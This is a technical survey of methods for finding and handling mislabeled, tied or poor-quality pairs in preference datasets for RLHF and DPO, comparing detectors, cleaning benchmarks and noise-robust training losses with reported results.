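Most detectors flag a pair when its label contradicts some other judgement of the same two responses. They find many wrong labels, but they also flag pairs that are hard to judge or reflect minority tastes, and they miss a poor preferred response if the rejected one is even worse. In a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, the most reliable one dropped every pair whose label disagreed with a majority of six reward models. Flipping suspect labels usually gave a worse model than no cleaning.

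| Signal | Wrong label | Near-tie | Inconsistent labels | Poor preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model votes | Yes, unless the models share the error | Yes, as a score gap near zero | Only as a small gap | No |
| Perplexity difference | Yes, after training on clean pairs | Only as a small difference | No | No |
| AI judge | Yes, unless it shares the error | Yes, if it may declare a tie | No | Only if it also grades each response |
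| Held-out loss or implicit margin | Yes, mixed with hard pairs | Yes, as a loss near 0.69 | Only as a higher loss | No |
| Influence on held-out loss | Yes, as a harmful pair | Only as weak influence | No | Only if the held-out test measures quality |
| Absolute quality threshold | No | No | No | Yes |
| An annotator's own contradictions | No | No | Yes | No |

### Votes of several reward models

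A reward model can disagree with a label it was trained on, because similar pairs pull its scores the other way. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* uses this to check the labels in HH-RLHF:

1. Train ten reward models on the same pairs, in a different order each time.
2. In each model, subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score.
3. Average the ten differences to get the pair's preference strength. A negative value means that the models, on average, reject the label.

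About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength. The researchers sorted a validation set by strength and compared the original labels with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with strengths near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. A strongly negative strength is therefore good evidence of a wrong label, at least by GPT-4's standard, and a strength near zero suggests a near-tie. In one pair with a strength of 0.003, both responses answered a request for a running routine with much the same question.

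A reward model trained only on the strongest tenth of pairs did not reach the best validation accuracy, because its loss quickly fell to zero and it learned surface patterns.

Correcting or softening the suspect labels also made reinforcement learning steadier. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, the language model's divergence from its starting point grew evenly with the corrected reward models, but rose fast and erratically late in training with the ordinary one. GPT-4 judged the language models trained with the corrected reward models clearly better on provocative prompts and only somewhat better on helpfulness.

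The vote can also come from reward models trained elsewhere. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied one to several open DPO datasets and found that it disagreed with a non-negligible share of the labels in most task categories. Either way, the vote depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a poor preferred response such as "A few minutes, it depends" can pass easily if the rejected response, such as "Fifteen minutes", scores lower.

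### Perplexity differences within a pair

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so text that the model would readily write has a low perplexity. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, base their detector, PerpCorrect, on the difference

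log PPL(x, y⁺) − log PPL(x, y⁻)

A high value makes the label suspect, because the model is less likely to write the response marked as better. With an ordinary starting model this doesn't work, since the differences for right and wrong labels form a single hump around zero. PerpCorrect therefore trains a separate copy of the model first:

1. Train the copy with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels someone has checked.
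2. Compute the difference for every pair in the noisy dataset. Fit two normal curves to the results, one for right labels and one for wrong ones.
3. Add the most extreme pairs at both ends to the training set, flipping those with the highest differences, and train again. Repeat this until the curves separate.
4. Flip every pair above the point where the curves cross.

Kong and colleagues tested this method by randomly flipping labels. On the Golden HH dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, the method raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on held-out data after DPO from 53.2% to 94.9%. At a flip rate of 10% the gain was smaller, from 92.5% to 97.5%, and with PPO there was no gain. On a harder dataset of crowd-sourced conversations from OpenAssistant, accuracy at 40% flips rose from 52.4% to 68.5% with another model. Checking more pairs improved accuracy, but going beyond 50 added little. On Golden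 HH at 40% flips, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 checked pairs, 95.4% with 50, and 96.0% with 200.

Testing on random flips favours the method, because natural errors cluster on close pairs, where the two curves overlap. The method is also slow, because it trains a full-size model several times and recomputes every pair's perplexities in each round. Finally, a low perplexity doesn't mean a response is good, since vague text is easy to predict.

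### AI judges

The most direct check is to ask a strong language model which response is better, as the audit of HH-RLHF did four times per pair. Requiring several judges to agree reduces false alarms. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) needed small sets of reliable pairs, 256 from TL;DR and 512 from HH-RLHF, and flipped a label only if three different models all called it wrong. If each judge independently catches 70% of wrong labels and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones, requiring all three to agree cuts wrongly rejected labels to 0.1% but catches only 34% of the wrong ones. Real judges share biases, so their false alarms will overlap more than those of independent judges.

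A judge that checks a pair shouldn't see the existing label, because it may simply accept it. Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and the people missed 91% of the swaps. Fifteen language models detected nearly all swaps when their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt, but missed more than half without it. Under explicit social pressure, the models almost always accepted the swapped choice.

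### Held-out loss and implicit margin

DPO's loss can be used to detect a bad pair if the model that computes it has never trained on that pair. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a method called Selective DPO that does this. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who measured the effect of artificial noise.) They split the dataset randomly into halves, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this for three splits and average each pair's three losses. They then train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average losses, in order of increasing loss.

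This loss carries the same information as the implicit margin. A loss above 0.69 means the margin is negative, so the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. If most pairs in one half favour accurate answers, a pair in the other half that prefers "Fifteen minutes" will have a high loss.

A correctly labelled exception will also be hard to learn. For example, water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, so an egg needs longer than the usual six minutes. A pair that prefers "eight minutes" for a cook in the mountains is correct, but it contradicts the general pattern and may look just like an error. Models learned the same examples in much the same order across different runs, which shows that some pairs are consistently harder to learn but not whether their labels are wrong.

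### Influence on held-out loss

A more ambitious approach asks whether training on a pair would improve the model on other pairs. Let ℓ be the loss on one pair and L the average loss on a held-out set. A training step of size η on the pair changes L by approximately

−η ⟨∇L, ∇ℓ⟩

The inner product is the pair's influence. The step lowers the held-out loss if the influence is positive and raises it if negative. Swapping the two responses reverses the direction of the DPO gradient and therefore the sign of the influence, so a mislabeled pair should have negative influence if the held-out labels are right.

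Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the pairs with the highest influence were not the best. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO on each third, using two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

- **Low influence:** the loss on test pairs rose and the average margin fell below zero, as if many labels were wrong.
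- **High influence:** the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. Training was widening the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others.
- **Medium influence:** the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the held-out pairs are an imperfect measure of what people want, so a pair that fits them too well can also be bad to train on. They therefore keep only the pairs that fit moderately well.

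Computing exact influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one of the fastest chips then available, even for the 1-billion-parameter model. Two other scores took five minutes. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the difference between the current model's loss on a pair and the loss of a model trained on the held-out set. Zhang and colleagues keep pairs with mid-range values on both scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, this selection kept 64% of UltraFeedback and raised the win rate over the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts from 78.4% to 87.1%. Training on a random 64% gave 75.9%. Training on only the discarded pairs still gave 61.2%, so those pairs were less useful but not harmful as a whole.

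The selections also differed between models, most of all between model families. So a list of bad pairs made for one model may not suit another.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect complex labeller biases in reward-model data. This is an advantage over a vote of models that all learned the same bias, if the held-out labels are free of that bias. Influence functions still do not detect poor preferred responses when the held-out loss measures only whether the model orders pairs correctly.

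### A poor preferred response needs an absolute test

Detecting a poor preferred response requires a judgement of that response by itself. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, combine such a test with a comparison. They train a short prefix that makes an existing model safer, using a safer model's responses as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. With S(y) as a risk score, they keep a pair only if

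|S(y⁻) − S(y⁺)| > τ₁ and S(y⁺) < τ₂

The first filter removes near-ties. The second removes pairs whose preferred response is still unsafe, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a harmful answer to a more harmful one. Because the first filter ignores the direction of the gap, a pair with the two responses swapped can pass it, but will usually fail the second because its "preferred" response is the riskier one. The same design would work for helpfulness, with a minimum quality score in place of the maximum risk.

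A reward model is less suited to the second filter than to the first. Its training depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 may not indicate the same quality for a question about eggs as for a legal question. Filtered DPO avoids this problem by comparing the preferred response's score with that of the model's own answer to the same prompt.

Judging a single response is also harder in practice than comparing two. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The probes were 5 to 15 points less accurate at telling whether a single response had been preferred or rejected than at picking the preferred one of two. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a response can be preferred in one pair and deserve rejection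 in another.

Sometimes poor responses result from a poor prompt. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, had a model write two responses to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and flagged the prompt if either response scored below a fixed threshold. GPT-4o then rewrote the flagged prompts to make them clearer or more complete, and the model responded to the new versions. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after DPO.

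| Data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 11.9% |
| Original prompts, filtered | 9.0% |
| Rewritten prompts | 18.8% |
| Rewritten prompts, filtered | 10.1% |

Filtering did worse than using all the original data. The threshold was strict, at about the top 30% of the initial scores, so the filter may have left too few pairs. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core of the original task. The rest changed the task, which may account for part of the gain.

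### Should flagged pairs be dropped or flipped?

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pairs are mislabeled. A detector flags 70% of the mislabeled pairs (1,400) and 10% of the 8,000 correctly labeled pairs (800). Of the 2,200 flagged pairs, about 64% are mislabeled.

| Action | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Drop the flagged pairs | 7,800 | 600 | 7.7% |
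| Flip the flagged pairs | 10,000 | 1,400 | 14% |

Flipping the flagged labels corrects 1,400 errors but makes 800 correct labels wrong, and 600 errors remain undetected. However, it keeps more data than dropping the flagged pairs. Since the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², multiplying the number of pairs by (1 − 2ε)² gives the equivalent number of clean pairs. That number is 3,600 without cleaning, about 5,600 after dropping and about 5,200 after flipping, so dropping is slightly better here. Flipping would be better if more than about 70% of the flagged labels were wrong and the unflagged pairs stayed the same.

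The same detector does much worse on cleaner data. If only 500 labels are wrong, it flags 350 of them along with 950 right ones, and flipping all the flagged labels raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 11%. Dropping the flagged pairs lowers that share to 1.7%, but the loss of data almost cancels the benefit. The remaining pairs are worth about 8,110 clean pairs, compared with 8,100 before.

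These calculations assume that errors are random and that each pair has at least one good response. If both responses are bad, flipping the label only makes the other bad response the preferred one. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looks for pairs that contradict similar ones and has an arbitrator confirm the errors. It then flips the labels confirmed as wrong and deletes pairs in which both responses are faulty. Retraining a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on cleaned versions of HH-RLHF raised its accuracy on three sets of test pairs by at most about 0.6 points.

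### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Eight of them use an AI judge or reward models, and each of these detectors comes in a version that drops the flagged pairs and one that flips them:

- **AI judge:** GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
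- **Reward gap:** eight reward models trained on the dataset itself score the pairs, and the method flags those with the smallest average gap.
- **Unanimous or majority vote:** six publicly available reward models vote, and the method flags a pair if all of them, or more than half, prefer the rejected response.

The other five are heuristics. Two ignore the responses and keep the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags or the most varied tags. Three use a "fit" score, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

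Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, then trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on the preferred responses followed by DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
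| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompts with most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
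| Prompts with most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Fit of preferred response, drop | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Fit gap, drop | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Fit gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Dropping the pairs flagged by majority vote was the only method that improved the score on all four datasets. Five detectors were tested both with dropping flagged pairs and with flipping their labels, which gives 20 direct comparisons. Dropping scored higher than flipping in 16 of them. Compared with no cleaning, dropping improved the score in 13 of the 20 cases, while flipping improved it in only three.

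Yeh and Li attribute this partly to the kinds of pairs that the majority vote flags. They read 50 flagged and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so flipping the label couldn't help. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, and flipping made them wrong.

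The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flipped labels on DPO. The model first went through SFT on the preferred responses, so flipping a label also changed which text it imitated.

It is less clear why the majority vote did better than GPT-4o. Yeh and Li suggest that when both responses are harmful, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, whereas a panel is more likely to remove it. But if six voters chose at random, more than half of them would reject the label only 34% of the time, so the panel would keep more of these pairs than a single judge would. A difference in preferences between GPT-4o and the reward models is at least as plausible an explanation.

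Some of the results are hard to explain by wrong labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs that all six models rejected halved the score, while dropping a larger set that includes those pairs raised it by a third. Selecting prompts by their tags, without using the labels, did better than most of the detectors. Small differences may also be due to chance. On HH-RLHF, dropping 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs by reward gap gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06 respectively, and the main table uses the best of the four.

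Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the new model's answer to be at least as good as the answer from the model trained on uncleaned data. These results look more favourable, since most methods score above 50%, but the measure counts ties as successes and uses 200 prompts.

They then tested two methods in other settings, the majority vote and the selection of prompts with the most tags. The table shows in how many cases cleaning raised the average score.

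| Setting | Majority vote, drop | Prompts with most tags |
|---|---|---|
| Eight training methods, four datasets | 30 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Five base models, four datasets | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The training methods were DPO, CPO, SLiC, KTO, AOT, IPO, rDPO and ORPO, and the base models had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The majority vote helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF with every base model. It failed in five cases across base models, all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, where its gains with Llama-3-8B were already small.

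PrefCleanBench has no true labels, so it can't show how many wrong labels each method caught. Researchers can calculate a detection rate, like the 70% in the example, only when they have flipped the labels themselves.

### Are hard pairs harmful or instructive?

Researchers disagree about what to do with pairs that have a small or negative implicit margin. Selective DPO drops them, and training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. As evidence, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

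Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping only the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, because a pair the model already orders confidently has little weight in the DPO gradient. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with smallest margins |
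|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The hard tenth did about as well as the full data or better, but a random tenth did nearly as well. The hard tenth scored only 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than the random tenth, which is close to the ordinary variation between runs on this benchmark. For reward models, the full data gave higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets.

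The gradient argument from Qi and colleagues covers only pairs with a positive margin, and shows that those near zero have the most weight. But they rank pairs by the signed margin, so the most negative come first, and these are the pairs most likely to have wrong labels.

The two groups measure difficulty with different models. Gao, Li and colleagues use copies of the model they are about to train, so a high loss means this model can't learn the preference from half the data. Qi and colleagues use a different model that has already been through preference training. Difficulty transfers only partly between models, since Gao, Li and colleagues got better results for a 7-billion-parameter model with its own ranking than with a smaller model's.

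Neither score can separate a hard pair from a wrong one, and many pairs will be both if noise is as uneven as Pan and colleagues argue. Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether their hard pairs were mislabelled by flipping the labels of the hardest 40%, which didn't help. This shows that the labels weren't mostly wrong, but flipping would also have changed nothing if half of them had been wrong. They used a small, high-quality dataset, so the result may not hold for noisier ones. In HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the weakest labels, keeping the hardest pairs would mostly teach a model the reverse of what GPT-4 prefers. Checking a sample of the hard pairs by hand would show whether they are mostly mislabelled.

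Some methods compromise. Zhang and colleagues drop both extremes. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, report that difficult pairs can destabilise DPO but still contain useful information, so they apply DPO to the easy pairs and use the hard ones for SFT. This avoids relying on a doubtful comparison, but the model then imitates the preferred response directly, so that response has to be good.

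### When the detector learned from the same data

A detector trained on the data it checks can't flag an error that it has learned as a rule, and it may even flag the labels that contradict the error. In the earlier example, judges pick the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels flags the other 30% as errors. Dropping those pairs leaves a dataset in which the longer response always wins, so the margin in favour of length can grow without limit instead of settling at 0.85.

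Training ten models in different orders doesn't prevent this, because all ten learn the same preference. Splitting the data in half doesn't prevent it either, because both halves contain that preference. Both techniques help only against isolated errors that a single model might memorise.

A detector can work poorly even when accuracy on test pairs is good. In Wu's experiment with flipped labels, score gaps shrank while accuracy barely changed, so a detector that depends on those gaps could get worse without a noticeable drop in accuracy.

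Outside information can avoid this circularity, whether it comes from a small set of checked pairs, as in PerpCorrect, or from reward models trained on other data. But the choice of outside source then determines what counts as an error. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the ordinary reward models matched the original validation labels better than the corrected ones did, but the corrected ones did better overall when the tests included GPT-4's labels. The paper attributes the first result to overfitting to noise, which is correct only if GPT-4 is right more often than the original labellers.

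### Minority preferences

Cleaning methods usually treat disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes this as a common abstraction. If one judge in five sincerely prefers a short answer to one with an explanation, a detector that has learned the majority's preference will flag that judge's labels. Dropping those labels makes an 80% preference look unanimous, and flipping them records the judge as preferring the answer with the explanation.

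Detectors that compare a pair with its neighbours may also wrongly delete pairs on rare topics, because they have little evidence when no similar prompts exist. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* therefore exempts the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion.

Ghafouri and colleagues compare each person's ratings with one another rather than with the majority's. They find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person rated, and count a contradiction if the two ratings differ by at least 15 points. Someone with unusual but consistent tastes therefore passes the test. The method can still raise false alarms, because two prompts may be worded similarly but differ in a detail that matters. It also requires a record of who gave each rating, which most preference datasets don't include.

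## Can the training loss tolerate bad pairs?

When researchers flip labels, performance drops much less with several modified losses than with DPO. On unaltered data, the results of these losses range from worse than DPO's to more than 20 points of win rate better, and the gains may not come from tolerating wrong labels. None of these losses can detect a poor response that is correctly labelled as the better of the pair, and some push the model towards such a response more strongly than DPO does.

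### Assuming one flip rate for every pair

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Let L(given) be the DPO loss with the label as it stands, and L(reversed) the loss with the two responses swapped. cDPO minimises

(1 − ε) · L(given) + ε · L(reversed)

where ε is the flip rate that the developer assumes. In this section, m is the implicit margin in favour of the response marked as better. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO lowers a pair's weight in the gradient from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. The weight reaches zero at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 for an ε of 0.2, and is negative beyond that. A pair with a single label therefore can't push its margin towards infinity, as it can in DPO.

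This limits memorisation but doesn't undo the noise. If the same comparison recurs and a fifth of its labels are wrong, plain DPO already settles at a gap of 1.39. cDPO discounts the labels a second time and settles at 0.75. At a flip rate of 40%, cDPO settles at 0.08 and plain DPO at 0.41, so cDPO still orders the responses correctly but leaves almost no gap between them.

Robust DPO (rDPO), by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

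[(1 − ε) · L(given) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works on average, let R be the DPO loss on a pair when its label is right and W the loss when it is wrong. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and rDPO gives [(1 − ε)R − εW]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is wrong, and R and W trade places. In the average, the two W terms cancel and R has the coefficient

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1

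The average is therefore exactly R, the loss on clean data, but the variance is larger. The table shows the calculation for a pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 2, where R is 0.13 and W is 2.13.

| Flip rate | Coefficients | Loss, right label | Loss, wrong label | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 and −0.33 | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 3 and −2 | −3.87 | 6.13 | 0.13 | 4.90 |

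Plain DPO has standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.98 on the same pair. Without the division by 1 − 2ε, the numbers would be smaller, but the average would shrink by the same factor.

rDPO also pushes harder on every label, right or wrong. Its weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below 0.33 at an ε of 0.2 or below 2 at 0.4. It relies on right labels outvoting wrong ones across many pairs. If the model starts to memorise a wrong label on a pair it has seen only once, rDPO keeps pushing where DPO would ease off.

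Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses with injected noise. They trained GPT-2 large on 10,000 pairs to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true labels. After they flipped 40% of the labels at random, the average sentiment score was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. DPO also scored 0.99 on clean labels. The equivalent correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94.

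They also trained on HH-RLHF with its original labels. For Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. They chose an ε of 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on test pairs. The test labels also contain errors, and most estimates of HH-RLHF's flip rate are far above 10%, so the best setting of ε isn't necessarily the true flip rate.

### Overestimating the noise

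A third loss also assumes a single flip rate. It puts p = σ(m), the model's probability that the marked response is better, into the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels and takes the negative logarithm:

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss because its average differs from the clean loss. Wang and colleagues derived the same loss, apart from a constant, and called it unbiased DPO (UDPO). The two positions are compatible because the average loss still has its minimum at the clean solution when ε is correct.

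UDPO also weights suspicious pairs differently from DPO and rDPO. When the model's ranking strongly contradicts a pair's label, the UDPO weight approaches zero, while the DPO and rDPO weights are at their highest. UDPO gives the most weight to pairs whose two responses the model scores about equally.

Developers rarely know ε, but Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it is safe. The loss's minimum stays in the same place as long as the assumed rate is at least the true rate and below one half. They extend this result to flip rates that vary between pairs, provided the assumed rate is at least the highest of them. The result doesn't apply where more than half the labels are wrong, as may happen when judges prefer fluent mistakes.

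The proof also assumes that error-free judges would always choose the same response. Suppose instead that 80% of people prefer one egg answer, 20% prefer the other, and nobody misclicks. With an ε of 0.2, UDPO treats the whole minority as errors, and its ideal solution gives the majority's answer a 100% chance of winning. rDPO has the same problem, while plain DPO would have learned the correct figure of 80%.

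Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of HH-RLHF's labels at random and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the noisy data. Its win rate was 69.8% after DPO, 70.9% after cDPO, 84.4% after rDPO and 85.6% after UDPO. The same correction also helped reward models. For the Qwen reward model trained on equally noisy labels, it raised the win rate in the best-of-20 test from 43.9% to 58.2%.

### Distrusting labels without a flip rate

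IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed against overfitting, needs no estimate of ε. In the form Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give, its loss is

(m − 1/2)²

so every pair has a target margin of one half. A pair that overshoots the target gets pushed back. With recurring comparisons and random flips, the margin settles at (1 − 2ε)/2, which is 0.3 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.1 at 40%. IPO thus bounds the effect of any label but still shrinks the gap between good and bad responses.

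Dr. DPO (short for distributionally robustifying DPO) reweights the pairs in each batch so that those with a high loss count for less. A pair that wrongly ranks "Fifteen minutes" above "Six minutes, then cold water" loses influence once the model has learned to favour accurate answers. A correctly labelled pair also loses influence if its loss is high.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine a similar idea with filtering. Their loss adds a second term to DPO's:

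[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m)]

The added term can't exceed α however strongly the model disagrees with the label, so its gradient fades for badly misranked pairs. In the main experiments α was 14. Training then alternates between three steps:

1. Train the model with this loss.
2. Remove the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.
3. For each removed prompt, have the model write new responses and pair them with the original ones, always marking the original as better. Add the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

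The table compares the weight each loss gives a pair when ε is 0.2. A margin of −3 means the model strongly disagrees with the label.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| UDPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| ROPO | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Only UDPO and ROPO give less weight to a pair when the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one than when it scores the two about equally. The overall size of the weights matters less, since a different learning rate can compensate for it.

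Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random, and used GPT-4 as the judge. For Mistral on UltraFeedback, the win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 90.6% to 82.7% with DPO, but only from 91.1% to 87.7% with ROPO. On the unaltered labels, ROPO's loss alone scored 89.2%, slightly below DPO, and filtering raised that to 89.4%. ROPO passed DPO only when its third step added new pairs.

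### Estimating each pair's reliability

Errors are more likely on some pairs than on others, so a single ε is at best an average. *When Human Preferences Flip* presents FA-DPO, which uses the same loss as UDPO but gives each pair its own ε. A small logistic model predicts ε from the responses' lengths, probabilities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between this model and the language model. If the estimated ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the update reverses direction.

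To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues flipped labels based on the content of each pair, which harmed DPO far more than random flips usually do. They trained Pythia-1B on HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred responses. With 10% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 87.0% to 34.1%, while FA-DPO's was 88.9%. With 40% flipped, the win rates were 26.9% for DPO, 54.1% for rDPO and 78.6% for FA-DPO. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, FA-DPO also raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.1% to 68.5%, and that of Mistral-7B from 35.4% to 59.0%.

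These tests suit FA-DPO unusually well because a logistic model of features similar to its own generated the flips. FA-DPO's features don't depend on the order of the two responses, so it can learn that labels are less reliable when the lengths differ a lot, but not that judges wrongly favour the longer response. It can therefore only partly account for a shared bias of this kind.

RE-PO uses the current model to estimate the probability that each preference label is correct. It then trains on both the given label and its reverse, weighting the given label by that probability and the reverse by the remainder. It alternates between these two steps, as in expectation-maximisation.

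*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* learns the weights instead of using a fixed formula. A small network takes a pair's implicit margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The method makes a trial update to the language model with these weights, then translates prompts into Chinese and back to check whether the model still prefers the same responses. It adjusts the network to make those preferences more consistent before making the real update to the language model.

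This consistency check needs no verified labels, but it can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a model that always ranks the longer answer higher will still do so after someone rewords the prompt.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B and random flips only. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the same flipped labels. At 20% flips, the method with learned weights won 61.6% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65.1% on HH-RLHF, not counting ties as wins. The network gave unflipped TL;DR pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished unflipped pairs from flipped ones. The method still won 40.6% of comparisons in that setting and lost 16.6%.

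A much simpler weight, σ(m), did nearly as well in several settings, including TL;DR at 30% flips (61.5% against 61.1%). The learned network was clearly better in others, such as TL;DR at 40% (61.1% against 49.4%).

### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

A near-tie needs neither reinforcement nor reversal. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, therefore add a third possibility. (They are not the Cho and colleagues who flipped labels by length.) Their method works as follows:

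1. Train with plain DPO for a short warm-up, by default about 7% of the run.
2. Subtract a running average from each pair's margin m and divide by a running standard deviation. Call the result z.
3. Turn z into three shares that add up to one. A high z favours "clean", a low z favours "flipped", and a z near zero favours "tied".
4. Mix three losses in those shares: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped, and log(1 + exp(|m|)) for tied, which is smallest when the margin is zero.
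5. Blend the result with plain DPO, relying on the correction more when one share is dominant.

If the three states start out equally likely and the method's temperature settings are 1, a z of −1 gives a flipped share of 79%. But z compares a pair's margin with those of other recent pairs. If the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a z of −1, so the method treats its label as probably flipped even though the model agrees with that label.

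The shares do contain information about errors. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flipped share than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time. The tied share responds more weakly to ties. On a separate dataset with several human judges per pair, it averaged 0.081 when the judges were unanimous and 0.100 when most called a tie. In ablations on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average win rate fell by 1.4 points without the tied state, 7.4 without the flipped state, and 10 without the warm-up and the blending.

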